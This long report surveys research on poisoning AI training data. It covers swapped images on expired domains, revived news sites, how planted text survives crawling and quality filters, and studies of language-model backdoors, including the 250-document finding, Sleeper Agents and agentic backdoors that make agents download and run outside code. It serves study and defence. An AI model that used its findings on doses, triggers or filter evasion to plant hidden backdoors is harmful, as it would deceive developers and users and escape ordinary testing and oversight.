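The weakness had existed for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had exploited it. They searched for domains that had changed owner since the dataset's release and whose images had also changed.

The researchers began with CC-3M because they had the original images for comparison. Among domains with more than ten images in the dataset, they found only one where the images looked different and the ownership had changed. It belonged to a squatter, whose server returned an advertisement for any image request. When they used a stricter comparison that flagged any change to a file, they found two more domains. In both cases, the original owner had let the registration lapse and then recovered it, and the images differed only in file format.

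LAION-400M was harder to check because the original images no longer existed. The researchers had only an image model's numerical summary of each one, which they compared with summaries of images they downloaded in April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images had changed by this measure, and 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes. Some were for sale and many still belonged to their original owners, but none appeared malicious.

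This is reasonable evidence that nobody had carried out a large, obvious attack on either dataset by 2022, but weaker evidence against a small one. The CC-3M search skipped domains with ten images or fewer, and the LAION-400M check covered only a small fraction of the changed domains. Many images also change for innocent reasons, which would make a few malicious changes hard to find. Neither check covered the other datasets in the table.

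### Would the swapped images have changed a model?

Earlier researchers had poisoned image models trained on about 3 million examples, but they assumed that the attacker could also write the captions. The captions are fixed in split-view poisoning, and LAION-400M is more than a hundred times larger. Carlini and colleagues therefore simulated the attack by replacing images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. They replaced only images from domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total.

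The model was a version of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart to OpenAI's CLIP. It learns to match pictures with captions and can then classify a new picture by finding the best-fitting label. If the same picture of something other than an apple appears next to many captions that mention apples, the model may learn that the picture shows an apple.

The researchers' first goal was to make the model give one particular picture a wrong label of their choice. They tried ten labels, replacing 1,000 images for each (about 0.00025% of the dataset), and succeeded for 60% of the targets. Their second goal was to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, treat a harmless picture as pornographic or otherwise unsafe. They tried ten pictures, again replacing 1,000 images for each, and succeeded with about 90%.

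With ten targets per goal, these percentages amount to six and nine successes. To save money, the researchers trained a single model with all the replacements in it, so 0.00025% is the share of the training set replaced for each target, not the total. Both goals concerned individual pictures chosen in advance, and the researchers did not try to make the model worse in general. They describe no step for removing duplicate images. Each target involved 1,000 copies of one picture, so removing duplicates before training would probably have weakened the attack considerably.

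### The reviewers' objection

In comments published with the paper, the conference's reviewers called the measurements valuable. Their main reservation was that the attack works only where standard integrity protections are missing. One such protection is the file fingerprint, which software distributors have long published so that users can detect changes. The reviewers thought that a study of what happens without such a check does not reveal a fundamental flaw in any established defence.

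Carlini and colleagues agreed about the condition but replied that it held for every large dataset of the previous decade. Three more were released without fingerprints after they first posted the paper. They compared the problem to SQL injection, a common way of breaking into databases that remains a danger because many programmers still don't use defenses that have been known for years. They added that dataset makers have a reason to hesitate to use fingerprints, because strict checks also reject images that have changed for harmless reasons.

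Both sides seem right. The attack is not technically deep and does not exploit a new kind of vulnerability, but people who trained on LAION-400M in 2022 were still exposed to it because the dataset had no published fingerprints to check downloads against. Two datasets in the table, PubFig and FaceScrub, did publish fingerprints, but they are tiny by current standards, and most of the tools people used to download them ignored the fingerprints.

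### What has changed since 2023?

Apparently no one has repeated the count of buyable domains, so the measurements in the table are three or four years old, and more of the listed domains may have expired since. Two later studies of DataComp, a family of image datasets from 2023, give a partial update.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, the largest DataComp dataset, which lists 12.8 billion image addresses with captions. The list also includes a fingerprint of each image, which could reveal a swap if the user's software checks it. The DataComp datasets had 2.2 million recorded downloads, half a million of them in October 2024. These figures count downloads of the lists and of smaller subsets, so they are not comparable with the 800 that Carlini and colleagues observed. Many people may have downloaded the list without fetching the images.

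Hong and colleagues tried to download a random sample of 12.8 million images in April 2025, and 21.4% failed. All of them had worked in March 2023. Most of these failures do not indicate a lapsed domain. The most common error, at 35.4% of failures, was a dead link, which can occur when a working site deletes a picture. Another 19.0% came from servers that refused access, sometimes to images that still opened in an ordinary browser.

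A year later, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) recorded missing domains separately in a larger download, described in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*. By 3 April 2026, they had tried 371.8 million addresses from DataComp and fetched 76.1% of them. The lookup found no such name for 2.9%, or 10.9 million addresses. That is higher than the expired share for any dataset in the table released since 2018, but the two measures differ. Oh and colleagues did not require four failed lookups, and a name such as images.example.org can disappear while example.org stays registered. They also didn't check whether any of the domains were for sale. Their download shows that researchers were still fetching hundreds of millions of images from a three-year-old list in 2026.

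Developers of image generators now commonly discard the original captions and have a model write new ones from the downloaded pictures. The simulated attack on LAION-400M relied on a mismatch between the old caption and the new picture. Recaptioning should make this form of the attack much less effective, because the new caption would describe the swapped picture. No one seems to have tested this, and it would not help developers who keep the original captions.

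Some dataset makers have stopped relying on links to other people's websites. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a collection whose maintainers store the images themselves, partly because others can change what a link leads to. The maintainers can store copies because they believe all the images are in the public domain. Copyright would make this difficult for a general collection like LAION-5B.

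### Old news sites under new owners

People buy old domains and fill them with new text, and several well-known cases involve news sites. The Unofficial Apple Weblog, or TUAW, ran from 2004 to 2015 and started publishing again in July 2024. Engadget's *Apple blog TUAW returns as an AI content farm* reported that many of the new articles were nearly identical to ones on MacRumors and other sites, and appeared under the names of people who had last written for TUAW more than a decade earlier. One of them, Christina Warren, found her name on more than 1,500 articles, next to an apparently computer-generated photograph. 404 Media found that the new owners had also recreated the site's archive by running the original articles through a summarising tool.

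Yahoo sold TUAW's domain, which had not lapsed, to a company called Web Orange Limited in 2024, without the archive, according to an Engadget report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Blog TUAW Returns as A.I. Slop*. Slashdot's *iLounge and the Unofficial Apple Weblog Are Back* adds that the company treated iLounge, another old Apple site, the same way, and that the TUAW name still had some value in Google's rankings. A buyer inherits the existing links to a domain whether the previous owner sold it or forgot to renew it.

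Other old publications have returned in a similar form. In WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, the journalist Kate Knibbs described how The Hairpin, a much-loved blog that had folded, came back online with generic articles, many of them about the meaning of dreams. Twin Cities Business' *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave* covers local newspaper sites such as news-reporter.com, which used to belong to the Washington News-Reporter in Georgia. At least 2,500 American newspapers closed between 2005 and 2022, so buyers have many other names to choose from.

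The owners of these sites seem to want advertising income and show no sign of trying to influence language models. Their articles would reach a training corpus by a different route from the swapped images. A new owner cannot alter any copies of TUAW that Common Crawl made before 2015, but surviving links from the site's years as a real news source still count towards its rank in later crawls. If the crawler returned after the 2024 sale, it would have stored the new articles under the same domain as the old ones, in some cases under the same journalists' names. A developer who trusted the domain because of its earlier reporting would then accept the new articles along with the old.

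## How much planted text survives crawling and filtering?

The new articles on TUAW's site can affect a language model only if they reach its training corpus, and most web pages drop out during crawling, extraction or filtering. *RefinedGAW* (2026), for example, documents a corpus of German academic websites that started from 1.88 billion captured pages. Failed extraction and a minimum length requirement removed 58% of them, and removing exact copies cut the remaining 786 million to 111 million.

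The inclusion probability of a planted text is the chance that it ends up in the final corpus. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated this probability for comments by inserting text into stored copies of web pages. In November, Zhang and colleagues published a study of text that opponents of AI had put online for crawlers to find. Neither team studied hacked sites or revived domains, but text from those sources would also have to survive crawling and filtering.

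### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues named their method HalfLife. It divides the inclusion probability into three parts:

P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text is captured) × P(page is not filtered out)

Multiplying the three probabilities gives the overall chance that planted text survives, because the second and third apply only to pages that passed the step before. Someone who posts a comment does not directly control any of the three. Site owners control the first, crawler operators and extraction tools determine the second, and model developers control the third.

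The first part is 3.4%, the share of sampled pages on which the researchers had detected comment sections.

The researchers used stored pages that already had comments, because posting on real websites could have harmed the people who use them. They replaced the comments with their own text, a question and answer averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction tool that Olmo 3's developers had used. After extraction, 71.9% of the planted comments remained. To check that a real comment would behave the same way, they also set up private copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their data, and posted comments there. Those comments appeared in both the page's code and the extracted text.

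Finally, they ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. The table applies their percentages to 100,000 crawled pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 2,440 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 700 |
| Page passes language filters | 40.4% | 280 |
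| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 130 |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of pages, so the inclusion probability is 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives a slightly higher figure, 0.15%. Both are shares of all crawled pages, most of which have no comments, and not the chance that one particular comment gets in. They would apply to a real corpus only if someone had posted on every page with a comment section.

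Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents available for that corpus, or 0.067%.

The comparison is rough because the two percentages have different bases. The comment figure is a share of crawled pages, and the Wikipedia figure is a share of the documents left after filtering. Since most crawled pages don't reach the corpus, the surviving pages with comments would make up a larger share of the corpus than of the crawl. But both figures count documents, not words. A planted comment is a few dozen words on someone else's page, while all the text of a Wikipedia article comes from Wikipedia, so planted comments could easily make up a smaller share of the corpus's words than Wikipedia does.

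### How far does the comment estimate apply?

The 3.4% is probably too high for a stranger without an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. They note that a site may block automated posting in ways the stored page doesn't show. A moderator may also delete a comment before the crawler arrives.

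The capture rate depends on the extraction tool and its settings. *RefinedGAW* uses settings that leave comments out, which would presumably remove most planted comments before filtering. Graf and colleagues list this kind of extraction among their proposed defences.

The filters removed most of the remaining pages, but much of this loss was due to language, so it isn't evidence that they recognised planted text. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of all the documents extracted from Common Crawl for that dataset met the threshold for English, almost the same as the 40.4% of pages with planted comments that passed the language step. Developers of a multilingual corpus would keep many of the pages that this step removed. Graf and colleagues also warn that planted text could more easily make up a large share of a corpus in a language with little text online.

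The filters kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted comments, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters score whole documents, so the article above a comment probably affects the score more than the comment does.

Duplicate removal may reduce the count more than the researchers' estimate suggests. Their check for duplicate documents made no difference, but their pages all came from one crawl. Olmo 3's developers removed exact copies across all the crawls they used, so a page with a planted comment that appeared unchanged in ten crawls would count once.

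All these figures come from one public pipeline. Graf and colleagues inserted a fixed amount of text directly into the training data, so their training runs on planted comments do not measure how much text survives crawling and filtering.

### Advertisements

Advertisers can also put text on other people's pages. In programmatic advertising, an automated auction fills ad space as a page loads, so the site's owner may never see the ad in advance. Graf and colleagues found that this doesn't work as a way to get text into a corpus.

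Of more than a million advertising spaces examined on 330,567 pages from the same crawl as the comments, 92.9% were empty placeholders, 6.9% were impossible to classify and 0.15% were image banners without text. None contained a text advertisement. Common Crawl saves the code that a server sends but doesn't run the scripts that fetch the advertisements.

Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that works like a browser. Most of the ad spaces now filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. Another 5.6% contained text, none of it written by an advertiser. About two-thirds of this text was topic links that Google adds when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest was stray code.

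The result covers only advertisements that an outside network chooses. The researchers left out sponsored articles and other material that a publisher approves, because the publisher controls what appears.

### When developers rewrite the text

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to planted text that has already passed the filters. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase more than 250 documents for each of four types of poison, paragraph by paragraph.

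| Planted text | Share of documents in which it remained |
|---|---|
| A claim that one product or company is better than another | 65.3% |
| A trigger string in a harmful question and answer | 6.7% |
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the text that looked odd, including most trigger strings, so it would probably stop many backdoors of the kind researchers usually test. It kept about two-thirds of the plain claims, because a good paraphrase preserves the original meaning. In the second row, the trigger was usually gone, but the harmful answer remained in 70% of documents. Rewriting therefore gives developers some protection against strange strings but much less against ordinary false sentences.

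### Tarpits and Poison Fountain

Simulated comments can't show whether crawlers collect text that someone has planted. Zhang and colleagues, at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, looked for text generated by tools that AI opponents use against crawlers.

Some of these tools are crawler tarpits, which serve crawlers an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time and bandwidth. The researchers ran a crawler on a private copy of one tarpit, Iocaine, and stopped it after 1,500 requests, with 5,053 addresses still to visit. On an ordinary site with the same number of links per page, the crawler finished after 395 requests. Another tarpit, Nepenthes, generates its text with a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words tend to follow the previous ones. A few words in a row look normal, but the text as a whole makes no sense.

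Poison Fountain, by contrast, aims to damage the models themselves. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported its launch in January. The project's website describes machine intelligence systems as a threat to humanity and states, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies. Website owners can pass crawlers' requests on to the service, which returns newly generated text or code each time. At the launch, nobody knew how many owners would take part. Zhang and colleagues later found that the developer had written more than half of the posts in the project's Reddit forum.

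Three of the researchers checked 322 of the service's outputs by hand and found at least one error in 68% of them. Most read like normal code or documentation. A passage about baseball mentioned the "Fort Worth Astros" and another passage referred to Python 3.20, neither of which exists.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for such text at eight addresses in Common Crawl's six crawls from January to June 2026, and found it at three.

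| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| **Total** | **704** | **564** |

This is a tiny number in an archive that grows by about two billion pages a month. It is also a minimum, since the researchers counted only addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. They found another 4,353 distinct documents on two sites run by Iocaine's developer, but left them out because no post in their data mentioned those sites.

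All three addresses in the table belonged to the tools' developers. The captures show that Common Crawl will store such text, but not how often it does so from ordinary sites that install one of these tools. The researchers checked one site where someone else had deployed Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it.

### One page in FineWeb

Not every page in Common Crawl ends up in a training corpus, so the team also searched FineWeb. The version they searched ends with crawls from June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. Of the three sources, only Nepenthes had been online early enough to be included.

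Common Crawl captured 53 Nepenthes pages in four crawls during 2025. Two of these crawls contained 36 of the pages. Zhang and colleagues scanned the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those two crawls and found one of the 36. Its text included the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985. The time recorded for the page matched the Common Crawl capture to the second, so both copies came from the same visit.

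One page roughly matches the researchers' own tests. When they ran archived Nepenthes pages through a reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline, 3% survived, and 3% of 36 is about one. A single page of nonsense is very unlikely to affect a model trained on hundreds of millions of documents. It matters because it is a confirmed case of generated text passing from a live website through Common Crawl into a published corpus.

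### What did the filters keep?

To measure survival on a larger scale, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and generated thousands of tarpit pages. They ran this text, and real documents for comparison, through reproductions of the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM pipelines.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
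| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, two versions | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Poison Fountain's text survived filtering more often than the raw crawl in two of the three pipelines, mostly because only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English. The raw pages that passed the language check are a fairer comparison, and 33.2% of them survived FineWeb's pipeline and 46.8% survived C4's. Compared with those pages, a smaller share of Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb's pipeline and a slightly larger share survived C4's.

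FineWeb's filter was stricter, but it did not detect the errors in Poison Fountain's text. A single formatting rule accounted for 97.2% of the removals. Most of the text resembles technical documentation, and the same rule removed real documentation at an even higher rate.

The tarpit pages mostly failed, but the blogger's tarpit was an exception. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of its archived pages and C4's kept 63.6%, even though their text was also generated nonsense. When the researchers rebuilt the tarpit with their own text and varied the layout, survival rates differed sharply between layouts. DCLM's pipeline rejected every page of the rebuilt tarpit in its original layout, but it keeps very little text of any kind and passed only 1.2% of documents from the finished FineWeb corpus.

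The results for code were clearer. Developers of programming models usually take code from public repositories such as GitHub, so the researchers used the filters for StarCoder2, an open model for writing code. These accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. In the sample that the team had checked by hand, filtering made almost no difference to the share of code documents with errors, which was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% among those accepted.

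The code result applies only if someone uploads Poison Fountain's code to public repositories, because StarCoder2's pipeline does not take code from web pages. All ten archived code documents from Poison Fountain also passed, but ten is a small sample.

Zhang and colleagues tested only public pipelines and did not train any models on the text they collected. Nobody outside the large AI companies can run the same test on those companies' private pipelines. The companies may visit other sites, run scripts that Common Crawl ignores, or apply unpublished checks.

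### Why a false page can score well

Zhang and colleagues also tested three published poisoning attacks by comparing each poisoned document with its clean original. The attacks involved film reviews, code suggestions and a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests. Survival rates for the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned versions survived more often.

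The design of the quality filters helps explain this. Many quality classifiers, like Olmo 3's, learn from examples of good documents and ordinary web text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier of this type would assign to a document x:

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here, p_good(x) is how likely the document would be in the good set, and p_web(x) is how likely it would be in ordinary web text. A document scores well if it resembles the good set and does not resemble ordinary web text. The formula has no term for whether the document is true. Changing one word on the clock museum's page so that it told readers to wind a clock in the wrong direction would hardly affect its score.

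Nait Saada and colleagues concluded that these classifiers mostly measure similarity of style or subject. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had a language model reword 100,000 web documents without changing their information. Average scores rose under all three quality classifiers they tested, and roughly 5–7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted.

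When Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM's classifier directly to Poison Fountain's text, it rated 42.6% of the text as good enough to keep, compared with only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. Earlier steps in DCLM's pipeline removed most of the Poison Fountain documents, so few would have reached the classifier in practice.

Quality filters can still be useful. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on filtered and unfiltered web text, and stricter filtering generally improved results on a test of school science questions. But developers use these filters to remove junk, so there is no reason to expect them to catch a well-written falsehood.

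Checking facts automatically is much harder. Zhang and colleagues had six language models look for errors in Poison Fountain's output, with the same instructions as human reviewers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the people scored 0.92 with one another, but the best model scored only 0.57 against their combined judgement. The models were especially poor at spotting broken logic, which often requires reading the whole document. Stronger models may do better, but running one on billions of pages would cost far more than running the small classifiers that developers use now.

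### What would differ for hacked sites and revived domains?

Nobody has published an inclusion probability for text planted on hacked sites or revived domains. Adjusting the figure for comments wouldn't give one, because every part of the formula would change.

The first part would depend on how many sites are taken over rather than on comment sections, because an intruder or a domain's new owner can change any page on a site. The counts of hacked servers and lapsed domains cover only particular campaigns and datasets, so they don't give that number.

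HalfLife also assumes that the crawler visits the page, since Graf and colleagues started with pages that Common Crawl had already stored. For a hacked site, that visit is uncertain. The crawler would have to find any page the intruder had added and arrive before the owner repaired the site. If the intruder used cloaking, the crawler would also have to be one that was shown the spam. A revived domain has no previous owner who might clean it up, and old links to it make a visit more likely than for a new site.

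Extraction tools are designed to find a page's main text, so they should keep text planted there more often than text in a comment. It is harder to predict whether they will keep text that an intruder has hidden from human visitors, and neither team tested this.

The filters would also be scoring different material, because a planted comment shares a page with somebody else's article, while an intruder may write a whole new page. Crude gambling spam is likely to be removed, at least in Olmo 3's pipeline, where one rule removes documents with common spam phrases and another removes those with heavy repetition. Other pipelines may be less effective, since Šuppa and colleagues found pornographic spam in the Slovak part of FineWeb2. A quality filter would be less likely to reject the generic articles on a revived news site, which are much more like ordinary web text.

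Duplicate removal could discard planted text or preserve it. Olmo 3's pipeline keeps the latest of several near-copies. If a crawl captured the museum's page after an intruder changed a sentence, and the museum restored it before the next crawl, the clean copy would normally replace the altered one. If the last crawl came before the museum restored the page, the corpus would keep the altered copy and lose the earlier clean ones.

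## How much poison does it take to change a model?

If a corpus keeps the altered copy of the clock museum's page, that page is one document among billions. Until 2025, researchers mostly assumed that the clean documents would outweigh it. They described an attack by its poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, which implies that a larger corpus needs more poison. At a rate of 0.1%, a trillion-token corpus would need a billion poisoned tokens, far more text than a museum's site could plausibly supply.

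The simulated attack on LAION-400M had often succeeded against image models with only a tiny share of the images replaced. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, and that this number hardly changed as the models and their training sets grew.

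### The 250-document result

The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest.

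The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. For the two smaller model sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, using a different random seed each time.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

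perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ)), summed over the n tokens of the text,

where p(tᵢ) is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. They counted an increase of more than 50 as noticeable damage.

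The backdoor did not work in any model trained with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at all four model sizes with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. According to Anthropic's account of the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The poison rates were therefore:

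- **600 million parameters:** 420,000 / 12 billion tokens = 0.0035%
- **13 billion parameters:** 420,000 / 260 billion tokens = 0.00016%

The rate fell by a factor of more than twenty, but the backdoor did not get weaker.

One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could cancel out the effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual text help test this because they vary the amount of text but not the size of the model. In the 600-million-parameter models, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in every case, so a fourfold difference in clean text mattered little.

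Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour. They took a half-trained open model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, and continued its training with poisoned examples meant to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

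In some fine-tuning, clean data may even help a poison work. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never produced the planted behaviour, which was answering in German. Mixing in clean examples made it appear, though too many weakened it. This is another reason not to assume that dilution always makes a model safer, although the result does not carry over directly to pretraining.

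Anthropic describes the behaviours it planted with 250 documents as "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety training. Earlier researchers had found these more harmful behaviours harder to plant. The largest training set in the experiments had 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the 5.9 trillion used for Olmo 3.

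Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so their experiment does not measure whether filtering would have removed them. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training. When they continued training the Pythia models on clean text alone, the German backdoor slowly weakened, and how fast depended on the way they had mixed in the poison.

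### What survives post-training?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues had studied that question a year earlier in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). (This is a different Zhang from the one whose team studied Poison Fountain.) They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data in two stages, first to imitate good conversations and then to learn from pairs of better and worse answers.

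| Attack goal | Planted behaviour | Trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produces gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeats its prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted, and was stronger in larger models |
| Belief manipulation | Prefers a chosen product or a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |
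| Jailbreaking | Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |

Jailbreaking failed. The trigger did not reliably make the models' answers harmful, but it often made them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern.

The result also differs from that of *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), in which backdoors survived safety training. Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of poisoned data. An outsider who can only put text on the web could not do this.

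Zhang and colleagues tested lower poison rates only for denial of service. The effect clearly persisted at 0.001%, or about a million tokens in their corpus, which is roughly in line with the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But Zhang's models all trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the poison's share of the text from the effect of its quantity.

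Belief manipulation is the most relevant of the four goals to ordinary web text, because it needs no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the subject. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and checked whether the model gave the planted answer in each pair a higher probability than the alternative. This test can detect a bias too small for a user to notice, so a positive result does not mean the chatbot would always state the false fact.

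### A preference between two companies

Graf and colleagues tested the same kind of manipulation with text like the comments they had inserted into web pages. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They mixed this material into part of Dolma 3's web text and trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on it. Afterwards, they used clean examples to train the models to follow instructions.

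The researchers tested each model on new questions, each with two possible answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. The score is how often the model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the planted company, so 50% means no preference. The table shows each model's score minus that of a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Model size | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
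|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, even the lowest poison rate raised the largest model's score from 52.5% to 63.7%. A hundred times as much poison less than doubled that increase. At 0.001%, the effect grew with model size, which fits the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, so at the same rate the largest model was trained on twenty times as much poison as the smallest. Because model size and the amount of poison rose together, the experiment can't show which of them made the effect grow.

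Instruction tuning removed most of the effect. The largest model's shift fell from 11.2 points to 2.3 at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, and from 18.7 points to 3.3 at 0.01%. At 0.1%, 2.6 points remained. Since the remaining shift did not grow steadily with the amount of poison, some of it could be ordinary variation between training runs.

The researchers formatted the poison in these runs as a conversation, with labels for the user and the assistant. They also tried plain text without labels, which looks more like a comment a person would write. In the largest model, the plain text caused a shift of 18.2 points at the 0.1% rate before tuning, but none of that shift remained afterwards.

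Graf and colleagues found a much weaker lasting effect than Zhang and colleagues did, although both tested preferences between companies. The teams used different post-training data and different measures, and Graf's largest model was smaller than most of Zhang's. Nobody seems to have compared the two setups directly to find out which difference matters.

### Can poison affect what an AI agent does?

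Many models now work as agents, which can run commands on a user's computer as well as answer questions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether poison in pretraining data could affect the commands an agent runs. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text from FineWeb, then used only clean data in the later stages that turned them into command-line agents. These stages included reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

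The poison was meant to make an agent issue a command that would download and run a stranger's program. The researchers tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of file path that a user might normally mention, and for 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

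The effect looks stronger over 32 attempts than it would to a user who tries once. In a single attempt, the command appeared 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string. These figures come from the more effective of two kinds of poisoned text. With the other kind, the file path led to a success on only 3.2% of prompts, even over 32 attempts.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they performed about as well as clean ones.

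Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poison. In five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, none of the agents issued the command after post-training. With 2,500 documents, agents issued it on at most 1.4% of prompts. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small percentages are uncertain, but 250 documents were clearly not enough to produce this behaviour in these tests.

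This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed for a gibberish backdoor stayed nearly constant across model sizes. The number for a harder behaviour could also be constant, just much higher. To find out, researchers would need to find an amount of poison that works reliably in one model, then test the same amount in larger ones. Hu and colleagues' small-dose runs are too few and too noisy to answer this.

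### Learning something that is not in the data

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn a response that never appears in its training data. To help dataset owners detect whether someone had trained on their data, they made poisoned texts that taught a model to give harmless secret answers to secret prompts. The texts contained neither the prompt nor the answer in full, but pushed the model towards connecting the two.

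The models had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and less than 0.005% of their training tokens were poisoned. To detect a secret, the researchers checked whether its tokens were among the model's most likely predictions. A random token from a vocabulary of 49,136 has a 20/49,136 chance, or about 0.04%, of being in the top 20, so several matches in a row are strong evidence that the model learned the secret. For the largest model, the probability of getting its result by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵.

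A filter that searches for the planted answer would not find it. But the poisoned texts looked like jumbled words, and a standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues also had to know how the model split text into tokens, and they did not test whether the effect survives post-training.

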